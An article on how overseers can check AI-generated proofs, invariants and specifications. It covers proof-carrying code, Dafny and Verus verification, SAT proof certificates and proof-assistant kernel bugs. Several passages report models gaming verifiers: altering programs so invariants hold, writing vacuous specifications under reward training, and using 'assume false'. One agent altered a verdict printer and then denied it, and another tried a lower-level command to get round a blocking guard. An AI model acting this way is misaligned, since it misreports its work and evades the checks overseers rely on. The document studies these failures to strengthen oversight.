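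The generator may choose intermediate predicates freely because the overseer checks each one against a policy that the generator did not write. In Necula's 1997 paper, the receiver itself attaches the precondition to the start of every program before computing the formula, which keeps the policy separate from the generator's predicates.

If the generator also writes the policy, a valid proof no longer guarantees that the program is safe. The generator could replace the requirement 0 ≤ i < n with "true", and a program that reads a[n] would pass. It could make the precondition "n is above 0 and below 0", a contradiction from which anything follows. It could also add a rule of inference under which every address is readable.

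A reviewer would probably notice any of those, but a small change could do as much damage. Necula and Lee's precondition includes the fact that a packet is at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network. If the generator could change 64 to 128, it could prove that a filter may safely read the eight bytes starting at position 120 of every packet. When a 64-byte packet arrived, the filter would read whatever the kernel had stored beyond it. The proof would contain no mistake, but its assumption that every packet is at least 128 bytes long would be false.

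People can also add rules of inference for innocent reasons. Necula admits that he and Lee chose their rules of arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as they needed them. This is safe as long as the overseer decides which rules to add. If the generator could add a rule whenever it couldn't finish a proof, it could add a false one.

Necula and Lee considered letting the generator propose a policy. The overseer would first have to establish that the proposed policy implies a basic notion of safety that she already accepts. She could then treat the proposal like an invariant, since she would be checking it against something the generator did not write. In 1997 Necula didn't yet have a good way to do this. He wanted untrusted users to be able to prove statements such as "all type-safe code is also memory safe" in a form that a machine could check easily.

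The packet-filter policy doesn't specify which packets a filter must accept, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass. But an overseer can require more than memory safety. Necula's textbook chapter describes a policy that prevents leaks by forbidding a program to send anything over the network after it has read a local file. This rules out some harmless programs, such as one that reads a file and then sends an unrelated greeting, but the overseer doesn't have to judge what each message reveals.

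### Stack maps

The harder practical problem was getting the invariants, which Necula and Lee call the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. For some policies, a compiler can supply them. A compiler for a type-safe language already tracks which values are numbers and which are array addresses, and an invariant for type safety is little more than a list of those facts. Necula uses the term "certifying compiler" for one that outputs this list and a proof along with the machine code.

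Java uses a simpler version of the same idea. A Java compiler produces a class file containing code for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. Before running untrusted code, the virtual machine checks that the code uses values consistently, for example that it never treats a number as an address. According to Necula, Sun's KVM, a virtual machine for small devices, required the code to include loop invariants, which made this check simpler and faster. Java programmers call these annotations stack maps. For the array program, the stack map at the top of the loop would record that s and i are integers and a is an array of integers.

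With the map, the virtual machine only has to check that the types match whenever the program reaches the point the map describes, instead of working them out by going round the loop. If the map lists s as an array when s is an integer, the check fails and the machine rejects the code.

### Language models that write invariants

The overseer needs more than types to check that the program returns the right sum. The postcondition is that s equals the sum of the whole array, and to prove it, somebody has to think of the invariant "s equals the sum of the first i elements, and i is at most n". When the loop stops, i is not below n, so i equals n and s is the full sum. A language model might come up with this invariant, which no type checker would.

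Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, gave this job to two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model receives a program and its specification, which it may not change, and adds invariants and other annotations until the Dafny verifier accepts the program or ten attempts have failed. Each model succeeded on about 86 per cent of DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs from the internet, and on between 94 and 100 per cent of three easier collections. Both models are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better. Some models may have seen the published solutions in training, which would matter for measuring how well they reason but not for an overseer, because a remembered invariant has to pass the same checks as a new one.

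A wrong invariant usually leads only to a failed attempt at verification. One test program searches an array for the first element larger than all those in an opening stretch, and returns the last position if it finds none. The model added an invariant that required the answer variable to hold the last position already when the search ran out, but the program sets that variable only after the loop. Dafny rejected the invariant. DafnyPro then deleted it, and the program verified with the remaining annotations. Deleting invariants is safe because Dafny rechecks whatever is left.

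Dafny can also miss an obvious fact, such as that an array is the same as the slice containing all of its elements. The model can add the fact as an assertion, which Dafny checks like everything else. Banerjee and colleagues wrote eight general hints of this kind for the models. On DafnyBench, the hints raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by about 10 percentage points, and deleting bad invariants raised it by about 3. Repairing 70 programs in the collection that did not compile added another 3.6 points.

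The models also cheated by changing the programs they were supposed to annotate. Adding annotations to a program with several loops is awkward, so researchers usually have the model write out the whole program again with the annotations in place, which gives it a chance to alter the code. One example program rearranges part of an array and begins by setting b to a + 1. The model proposed the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n. If a equals n, b starts at n + 1 and the invariant fails on entry. The model changed the first line to start b at a, so the invariant held for the altered program but still failed for the original.

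Banerjee and colleagues catch this with a program that uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the model's version and then checks that the rest is identical to the original. They report that the cruder checks in earlier work missed some cases, which inflated the published success rates.

Necula and Lee's kernel doesn't need such a comparison, because it will run any program that meets the policy and it computes the formula from the code it is going to run. Banerjee and colleagues' overseer wants a proof about one particular program, so she also has to check that the proof is about that program.

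The overseer must also watch for annotations that the verifier accepts without proof. Dafny's "assume" statement, like Lean's "sorry", stands in for a missing proof. A model that wrote "assume false" before a difficult step could prove anything after it. Such an assumption appears in the verification condition only as a hypothesis, as a precondition does, so the overseer has to forbid it or approve it herself.

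The generator can be a small model. Banerjee and colleagues trained two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on attempts by the larger models. Within five attempts, they succeeded on 68 and 70 per cent of 197 DafnyBench programs held out of their training.

These results are all for existing programs. If the model also writes the program, it can look for one that meets the specification without doing what anybody wanted. Tan (2026) found this in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* when he trained models to pass Dafny's checks.

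An overseer who uses Dafny also has to trust more software than Necula and Lee's kernel does, because Dafny relies on an automatic solver instead of receiving a finished proof. The solver looks for values that would make a formula false. If it reports that none exist, Dafny treats the formula as proved, although that answer comes with no example to check.

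## Solver answers that no solution exists

Dafny's solver is one of many programs that look for values meeting a list of conditions. If a solver finds such values, anyone can check them by putting them into the conditions. If it answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values work, the overseer has nothing to check unless the solver also writes a proof.

"Unsatisfiable" is often the answer people hope for. A security engineer may ask a solver to find an attack on a network and feel reassured when it reports that none exists, but a buggy solver that missed an attack would give the same answer. Program verifiers such as Verus also depend on these answers. Philipp notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) that Z3, the solver Verus uses, has had dozens of soundness bugs.

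### A refutation in two steps

The simplest of these programs, SAT solvers, handle variables that are either true or false. Each condition is a clause, which requires at least one of the items in it to be true. Here are four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables, we can try all four combinations and see that each one breaks a clause. We can't do this with 300 variables, because there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so the solver instead writes a clausal proof. This is a list of extra clauses, each of which has to pass a simple test against the clauses before it. The list ends with the empty clause, which nothing can make true because it has no items.

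In the LRAT format, each extra clause comes with a hint, which lists the earlier clauses that the checker should use, in order. Philipp refutes the four clauses in two steps:

| Number | Extra clause | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 |

To test clause 5, the checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. This contradiction means x must be true. The checker has nothing to suppose for clause 6. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

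Any values that satisfied the first four clauses would also satisfy clauses 5 and 6, but nothing satisfies clause 6, so the first four have no solution. The solver may choose the extra clauses freely, as an untrusted programmer may choose a loop invariant, because the checker tests each one. The first four must come from the overseer's own copy of the problem. A bad hint can make the checker reject a valid step, but it can't make the checker accept a false claim. If the hint for clause 5 were "1, 3", clause 1 would still force y to be true, but clause 3 would then be true as well. The checker would find no contradiction and reject the step, even though clause 5 follows from the first four.

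An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so a DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction, possibly among millions. A program that does this quickly is complicated. An LRAT checker only looks up the clauses listed in the hints, which makes it simple enough to prove correct. Philipp's specification for an LRAT checker takes 26 lines.

### A 200-terabyte certificate

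Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used a SAT solver to settle whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer. To write the problem as clauses, we can use one variable for each number, which is true if the number goes into the first group. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses: at least one of the three is in the first group, and at least one is not.

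We can divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²), but we can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). A certificate for 7,824 lists which group each number goes into and takes less than a kilobyte, at one bit per number. The proof for 7,825 takes almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte version, from which anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the full proof.

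*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result, using a formally verified checker and a proof format that includes hints. Solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time, adding the hints took 871, and checking took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. The hints increased the size of the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes, but checking never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. After this check, nobody had to trust the solver, only the checker and the translation of the problem into clauses. Faster checkers now exist. On proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, Philipp's verified checker matched the fastest unverified one he tested.

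An overseer who can check only short certificates can't check this one herself. The proof consists of a million separate cases, and if only one were wrong, checking a random thousand would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. She has to let a machine check the proof, and can then spend her own time on the checker's short specification.

### Eleven pigeons, ten holes

A proof can also be long because the format suits the problem poorly. For example, eleven pigeons can't fit into ten holes if each hole holds only one. Encoding this problem in clauses takes 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and 550 prevent two pigeons from sharing one.

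The resolution rule combines two clauses that disagree about one variable. From "x or y" and "x or not y", it derives "x", which is clause 5 in the example above. We can rewrite every test of that kind as a series of resolutions. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that even the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes.

Most people see the answer at once because they count, and clauses express counting badly. If the format allows inequalities, the proof is short. Each of the eleven pigeons has at least one hole, so there are at least eleven placements, but each of the ten holes has at most one pigeon, so there are at most ten. The proof can also be short if it may introduce new variables as abbreviations, as Stephen Cook showed in 1976. LRAT permits this through an additional kind of step, called RAT, which can add a clause that doesn't follow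 from the earlier ones as long as it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

An overseer who accepts only short resolution proofs would therefore have to reject a claim a child could confirm. She can allow more kinds of step, but then more rules in the checker must be correct. Rules that are sound in one format can also be unsound in another. Philipp excludes RAT steps from his formats for solvers that handle arithmetic, because they can lead to false conclusions there.

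No format avoids the problem completely unless NP equals co-NP. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) therefore has the overseer question the generator instead of reading a finished proof.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents build checkers for solvers' certificates, and trusted neither the agents nor the solvers. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the proofs and code. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but didn't review the code or proofs.

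For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They wrote the first in the proof assistant Isabelle, with a specification and a proof that the checker accepts only true claims. They wrote the second, faster one in the programming language Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. After review, Philipp froze each specification, and software blocked the agents from editing it. An agent that found a specification unworkable could only report the problem. Before accepting any work, a separate agent repeated all the tests from a clean start. In total, the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their copies came to about 5,000.

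Z3 didn't produce certificates that these checkers could read, so the agents extended it. For an arithmetic step, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality. For example, if x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3, adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the third. When Z3 can't justify a step, it writes a "hole", which the checker always rejects.

The system certified all 3,726 solver queries that Verus needed for 20 software packages. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a third checked the 16 that involved fixed-length binary numbers. This took 22 minutes, about as long as Verus's own run. Three of the packages were the new checkers, and the other 17 were small examples that Philipp already had or an agent had written. He says the result shows the format covers the code it was built for, and doesn't estimate how well it would do on other people's code.

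He also tested answer-set programming, in which people describe a problem with logical rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. The solver may claim that no such set exists, or that the one it found is the best possible, which is also hard to check because it means no better one exists. Both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from the solver clingo, and another 31 runs produced no valid proof.

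Every result comes with a trust manifest, a list of what the overseer must still trust. It includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that translates programs, the software that reads the input, the code that prints the verdict, and the specifications. A scanner compares the manifest with the code and stops if it finds an unlisted shortcut, such as a statement that Verus assumes without proof. The agents' own tests and reports don't count as evidence.

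Verus relies on Z3 to verify the fast checkers, so Philipp ran the checkers on Z3's answers about the checkers themselves. This would be circular without the Isabelle checkers, which depend on neither Verus nor Z3. The Isabelle checkers also protect against bugs in Verus. Philipp knows of three in his version that let Verus accept a false statement about a program. In those cases, Verus generates the wrong query and Z3 correctly finds that it has no solution, so the certificate is valid even though the statement is false.

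To catch some errors of this kind, the agents built a validator for the last step of Verus's translation. The validator reported full success in all six rounds of review, although its specification failed review in four of them. In the fourth round, a reviewing agent found a symbol that two parts of the system read differently. This mismatch let a false proof pass as both validated and certified. The agents fixed it, then compared the two parts on two million altered inputs and found no other disagreement.

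### Defects in checkers and solvers

Philipp's tests also found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, which could have made them accept false certificates. lrat-check accepted proofs in which the hints for the last step did not lead to a contradiction. lrat-trim misused clauses that are always true, such as "x or not x". drat-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it could check a different problem from the one in the file.

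He found defects in five solvers too. Z3, clasp (the solver inside clingo), Boolector and Bitwuzla could each report that a solvable problem had no solution. In one case clasp also reported an answer as the best possible when a better one existed. The fifth solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw a condition, so it could produce a valid proof that the conditions were contradictory after the user had withdrawn some of them. Philipp's LRAT checker accepted such a proof because it was correct, though for the wrong problem. His checkers for Z3's certificates avoid this by reading the original query directly.

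Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both defects in clasp, and Z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. The development version of lrat-trim already rejected the bad proof, Bitwuzla's bug had been fixed in a newer version, and Sundance's maintainers planned a fix. Boolector is no longer maintained, and drat-trim's maintainers hadn't replied.

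### Attacks on the process

Philipp then attacked his own system. He first told AI agents to deceive it, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. Before it stopped, one agent altered the function that prints a checker's verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed list of planted faults. The verified checkers rejected all five false LRAT proofs, and the validator stopped all 39 faults in the translation. But the ordinary software and procedures around them leaked in six places:

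| Safeguard | How a fault got through | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen specifications | The guard covered editing tools but not shell commands | The guard also checks shell commands |
| Scan for unproved assumptions | The scanner skipped some files that the program included | It follows included files |
| Scan for unproved assumptions | It read one line at a time and missed a shortcut split across two | It reads whole files |
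| Tests | No program looked for tests that test nothing | A new check catches seven kinds |
| Translation check | Agents could skip it, and had skipped it for one checker | Changes to a checker need a validation report |
| Printed verdict | A setting outside the program could replace the verdict | The manifest freezes the files that print it |

Philipp considers the last leak the most serious. The altered checker passed verification and all its tests, yet could print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. An outside reviewer pointed out two other ways of doing this that his first fix had missed. After further repairs, the system stopped every fault on the list, but the agents had the list when they wrote the repairs. The agent that managed the project had also written the list, so it may have missed some attacks.

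The guards still run under the same user account as the agents they restrict. An agent that got past one could also alter the manifest. During the tests, a guard blocked the managing agent from deleting a leftover file branch, and the agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover. A separate permission system blocked that command.

Philipp acknowledges that a frozen specification can be wrong. Freezing only stops the agents from changing it. Published standards also contain mistakes. In the standard that defines the language of solver queries, one definition has a misplaced parenthesis, and another, taken literally, disagrees with Z3 on 12,867 inputs. A specification may also permit something harmful. Philipp's LRAT specification requires only soundness, so a checker that secretly leaked its input would satisfy it.

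All the agents came from one family of models, so a reviewing agent may make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews. No human read the software that turns input files into logic. Philipp planted 18 errors in one such program, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led the program to certify false claims. The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18.

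### Bugs in proof-assistant kernels

Philipp's system still relies on Isabelle's kernel, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle, as in many other proof assistants. The December 2025 release of Isabelle also had a problem outside the kernel, where the command for checking a whole project failed to reject "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Isabelle as in Lean. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) traces this to a confusion of options and announces a replacement, which Philipp used.

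Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, had a bug in the check that stops definitions from calling themselves forever. The bug let users prove contradictions, and Rocq Prover (2025) lists the fix in version 9.1. VulnCheck described another flaw, unfixed at the time, in Rocq's command for listing the assumptions behind a theorem. The command can miss an unsafe assumption, though a standalone checker rejects the file.

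Lean's developers fixed three more problems in August 2026, after the kernel bugs of July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them, using the company's internal models. Each could lead to a proof of a false statement, but only from deliberately constructed input, according to the version 4.34.0 release notes (Lean, 2026).

- The kernel put expressions that it had found equal into groups, so its answer about two expressions could depend on which ones it had compared earlier. It now remembers only the pairs it has tested.
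- When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" and skipped a safeguard. It now rejects the input.
- Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and this count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean now freezes an object when its count overflows.

Lean's developers also began requiring a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce wrong results. These fixes first appeared in version 4.33.1. According to that version's notes (Lean, 2026), the independent kernel nanoda rejected both exploits of the first bug and was unaffected by the third, but accepted the false proof that used the second. The developers believe another independent kernel, lean4lean, doesn't have the second bug.

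Critics doubt that using more kernels solves the problem. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the compiler and the operating system beneath the kernel, and so on without end. It attributes nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz proof in July to blind spots that the kernels shared. But according to skybrian's excerpts from the developers' account, that proof exploited a different bug in each kernel, and nanoda's bug was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's.

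But kernels sometimes share errors. Nanoda had the same proposition bug as the official kernel, and lean4lean had the July bug because it copied the official kernel's treatment of the relevant definitions. An overseer who ran current versions of both Nanoda and lean4lean would probably have caught the July bug and all three August ones, but either kernel alone would have missed at least one.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) suggests proving the kernel correct in another theory, in addition to using short kernels and independent ones. Even then, the overseer relies on the logical theory behind the kernel. For claims such as "no input makes this program crash within a thousand steps", that theory only needs to be consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If the theory proved this claim but the claim were false, some input would crash the program within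 a thousand steps. A step-by-step trace of that crash could be turned into a proof in the same theory. The theory would then prove both the claim and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

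## Verified programs whose specifications the AI wrote

Even if the software that checks proofs is correct, a generator that writes the specification as well as the program and the proof can get a wrong program accepted, because it can choose a specification that the wrong program meets.

Say an overseer asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list. In slightly simplified Dafny, the generator sends her this:

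```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
    result := 0;
}
```

The keyword "ensures" introduces the postcondition, which here is that the result satisfies MaxCorrect. But any non-negative number satisfies MaxCorrect. Given [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0, and Dafny accepts the program because 0 is non-negative. An overseer who saw only the "ensures" line and the word "verified" would think the program finds the maximum. The example comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

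For a non-empty list, the right postcondition requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, a program could return 100 for [5, 3, 7], and without the second it could return 3.

### Five ways to make acceptance empty

In proof-carrying code, an untrusted programmer may choose the loop invariants because the overseer checks them against a policy that she wrote. Here the generator writes the policy too. It can get a program that always returns 0 past Dafny in at least five ways:

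| What the generator writes | Why Dafny accepts the program | How software could notice |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Dafny has nothing to prove about the result | Look for a missing "ensures" |
| A postcondition that is always true, such as "the result equals itself" | Every result satisfies it | Ask a solver whether any result could violate it |
| A contradictory precondition, such as "the list has more than five numbers and fewer than three" | No list satisfies it, so the program never has to be right | Ask a solver whether any list satisfies it |
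| A named predicate with a weak definition, such as MaxCorrect | 0 isn't negative | It can't, unless it knows what the overseer wants |
| The right postcondition, but with an assumption in place of the proof | Dafny treats the assumption as a fact | Search for "assume" and similar commands |

Of these faults, only the weak definition requires information about what the overseer wants to be detected, but milder versions of the others require it too. Suppose the precondition is that the list has exactly one number. This isn't contradictory, and a program that returns the list's first number meets even the correct postcondition. Software can't detect that the precondition is too narrow without information that the overseer has longer lists.

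A program with an empty proof may still be correct. One with no postcondition may return the maximum every time, but the overseer can't learn that from the proof.

### What 99 per cent verified can mean

To find out how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming exercises. They counted how many of the accepted programs had any postcondition and how many had one that mentioned a predicate or function from the accompanying specification.

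| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition mentions the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Dafny proved that the programs without postconditions halt and never read outside an array, because it checks both by default. But a program can meet both conditions and still return the wrong answer. On LiveCodeBench, about 3,600 programs that Dafny had accepted failed the tests. Even on HumanEval, where most programs passed, the share passing fell to 77.4 per cent on a more thorough set of tests.

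Nobody had asked the model to write postconditions, which is a good reason for their absence. In place of postconditions, the example in Li and colleagues' prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word, has a list of "expect" statements, such as "expect Max([5, 3, 7]) to be 7". Dafny tests these when the program runs but assumes they are true during verification. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report results, not Li and colleagues' pipeline. They also think the prompt may explain most of the gap, though they didn't test other prompts or model families.

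They also warn against reading too much into the 1.9 per cent. Their test for a mention of the specification is crude. A program that doubles a number x could have the postcondition "the result equals 2 × x", which is complete but would fail the test because it mentions no named predicate, whereas MaxCorrect would pass. The 5.3 per cent is easier to interpret, because a program with no postcondition certainly has no proof that its results are right.

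Vempaty and colleagues had run into the problem in their own pipeline, VCG, where separate AI agents write the specifications, the code and the proofs. Before releasing it, they found that about 27 per cent of the components Dafny had accepted had no postcondition that mentioned the specification. They made VCG reject such components, then had it write programs in Dafny, translate them into Rust and run them on hidden tests.

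Among the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.48 per cent) for a set of basic exercises failed the tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) for contest problems from the VeriContest benchmark. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that the fault could also lie in the translation into Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. In any case, people who ask for proofs because tests cover too few inputs may still need tests to check whether the specifications describe the intended behaviour.

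### When acceptance is the reward

Weak specifications are easier to prove, so people who keep whatever the verifier accepts will end up with many of them, even if the generator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, collected problems on which to test a tool that repairs proofs. One source was a set of programs that a model had translated from Dafny into Verus, with feedback from the verifier. Many of these programs had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the intended task. An always-true postcondition leaves nothing to prove, though an always-true precondition does no harm by itself because it excludes no inputs. Yang and colleagues filtered the set and kept 67 problems.

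Training can strengthen the tendency. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add specifications to existing programs. In one experiment, a model earned rewards only for output that compiled and that Dafny accepted. As training went on, Dafny accepted more of the model's output, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference specification for the same program kept falling. The model had learned to leave out clauses that Dafny might fail to prove and to write trivial ones instead.

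In a later paper, *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a small model with rewards for compiling and verifying, but got a milder result. The share of wrong outputs that the model's specifications ruled out rose slightly, from 17.8 to 19.1 per cent. This may be because Huang and colleagues' method gives no reward for blatantly empty specifications, such as a postcondition that is just "true". The two teams also used different measures and models of different sizes, so it's hard to say how strong the effect is in general. Neither team trained a model anywhere near as capable as the best current ones, which might find weak specifications that are much harder to spot.

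### Fixing the specification in advance

The most direct remedy is to give the generator a specification it did not write. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this "vericoding", where the model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications, removed those that failed their quality checks, and tested nine language models on the rest.

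| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The models date from 2025, and they had only five attempts at most tasks, so current ones would probably do better.

Bursuc and colleagues had to block several ways of cheating. Models could write "assume false" or "sorry" instead of a proof, so the software rejected any answer containing such a command. Models could replace a postcondition with "true", so the software didn't let them edit the specification. Some specifications defined the right result with a function that computes it, so a model could simply call that function. Dafny and Verus can mark a function as "ghost", so that proofs may use it but the running program may not. This helps, though a model can still copy the idea. Bursuc and colleagues also worried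 that a model might open a comment in one gap of the file and close it in a later gap, so that the verifier would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this.

But a specification that the model can't edit may still be bad. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful answers for each language and each source of problems. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. The models hadn't cheated on these tasks, but they wrote trivial programs when the specifications were weak enough to allow them.

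Language models, which had translated many of the tasks, produced some of the weak specifications, but people wrote others. Writing specifications by hand is also slow. Yan and colleagues mention that two computer scientists took about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a fixed specification in training. Each time the model submits a program, software extracts the specification from it and compares it with the original. Another check looks for assumptions in place of proofs. The scores then fall into these ranges:

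| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof, specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumption in place of a proof | −2 or less |

A model that can't finish a proof therefore does better by submitting what it has than by cheating or giving up. The software gives credit for incomplete proofs by counting the required facts that Dafny could prove. It fixes the list of required facts before the model starts, so the model can't earn credit by adding an easy one, such as the loop invariant "true". After this training, a model could write verified programs for 93.5 per cent of unfamiliar DafnyBench problems, up from 66.1 per cent.

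Ma and colleagues also trained a model on SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from real bugs in Python projects. Each problem comes with a specification of how the software should behave after the repair. The model writes a separate Python program and proves that it meets the specification. After training, the model succeeded on 100 per cent of unfamiliar problems, up from 56.3 per cent. When it also had to write the repair, 72.5 per cent of its repairs passed the project's own tests, up from 59.6 per cent. The proof covers only the separate program, so an overseer can rely on it to accept the repair only if she has some other reason to believe that the two behave alike.

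### Testing the specification

We can test a specification much as we test a program. Vempaty and colleagues' Post2Exe method, which comes with the VeriContest benchmark, turns the postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The tester then checks that this program accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. For the input [5, 3, 7], MaxCorrect correctly accepts 7 but also accepts 0, so it fails the test.

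Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full set of checks, including Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions, to the 1,316 VCG programs for contest problems that had passed both Dafny's verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7 per cent) passed every check. Most of the failures were presumably in the specifications, since the code had passed the hidden tests, and an overseer who ran only those tests would have missed them.

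Somebody has to supply the wrong outputs. In a benchmark, the designers do, but an overseer with a new problem has no such list. Huang and colleagues produce one automatically. They run the program on a few inputs, record what it returns, and have a language model suggest plausible wrong values. Take a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Their tests include these:

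| Input | Program's output | Wrong output to reject |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 |
| [] | −1 | 99 |

Suppose a specification requires a non-empty list and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every number in it. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99, because it guarantees nothing about the empty list, so it scores one out of four. The tests can therefore expose a precondition that is too narrow as well as a weak postcondition. A specification that allows any list as input, and also guarantees that the result for a non-empty list is one of its numbers, scores three.

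Huang and colleagues made this score half of the reward when they trained models to write specifications for existing programs. On a benchmark of longer programs, the share of wrong outputs that the largest model's specifications rejected rose from 18 to 24 per cent. The share of the model's output that Dafny accepted nearly doubled, to 10.4 per cent.

Dafny's acceptance also has to stay in the reward, because the easiest way for a specification to reject every wrong output is to reject every output, including the right one. When Huang and colleagues removed Dafny's acceptance from the reward for a smaller model, the model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but Dafny accepted less of what the model wrote than before the training.

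The tests are finite, so a specification can pass them all and still be too weak. A more serious problem for an overseer is that Huang and colleagues take the program's own output as correct, because they want a specification that describes the program accurately. Suppose the program has a bug and always returns the first number in the list, so it returns 5 for [5, 3, 7]. A language model might then suggest 7 as a wrong output, and the training would reward a specification for rejecting the right answer. To check whether the program does what she asked, the overseer needs outputs that come from her or from another source independent of the program.

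### References, agreement and judges

Yan and colleagues' remedy for falling quality was to compare each new specification with a reference. Write R for the reference and G for the one that the model generates. The model earns an extra reward if Dafny can prove two statements:

- R's precondition → G's precondition
- R's precondition → (G's postcondition → R's postcondition)

The first statement means G covers every input that R covers. The second means that, on those inputs, G guarantees at least as much as R. Adding this reward stopped the decline in quality, although Dafny then accepted slightly less of the model's output.

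A comparison like this depends on the reference specifications, and Yan and colleagues' came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues give an example of a reference specification that is too weak. The program searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The specification requires only that the name be in the list if the program returns true, so a program that always returns false would meet it.

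A model trained with the comparison reward added another guarantee: if the first item has the right name, the program returns true. This made the specification stronger than the reference, so the model received the full reward, and a stronger specification would not have increased it. But a program that checked only the first item would still meet the specification. A model trained with Huang and colleagues' tests wrote the correct specification, that the program returns true exactly when the name is in the list. Of eight wrong outputs, the reference rejected two, the specification from the comparison training rejected five, and the correct specification rejected all eight.

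References are useful for training, where one set can serve many models. They help less with the overseer's decision, because if she already has a reference she trusts, she can simply ask for a program that meets it.

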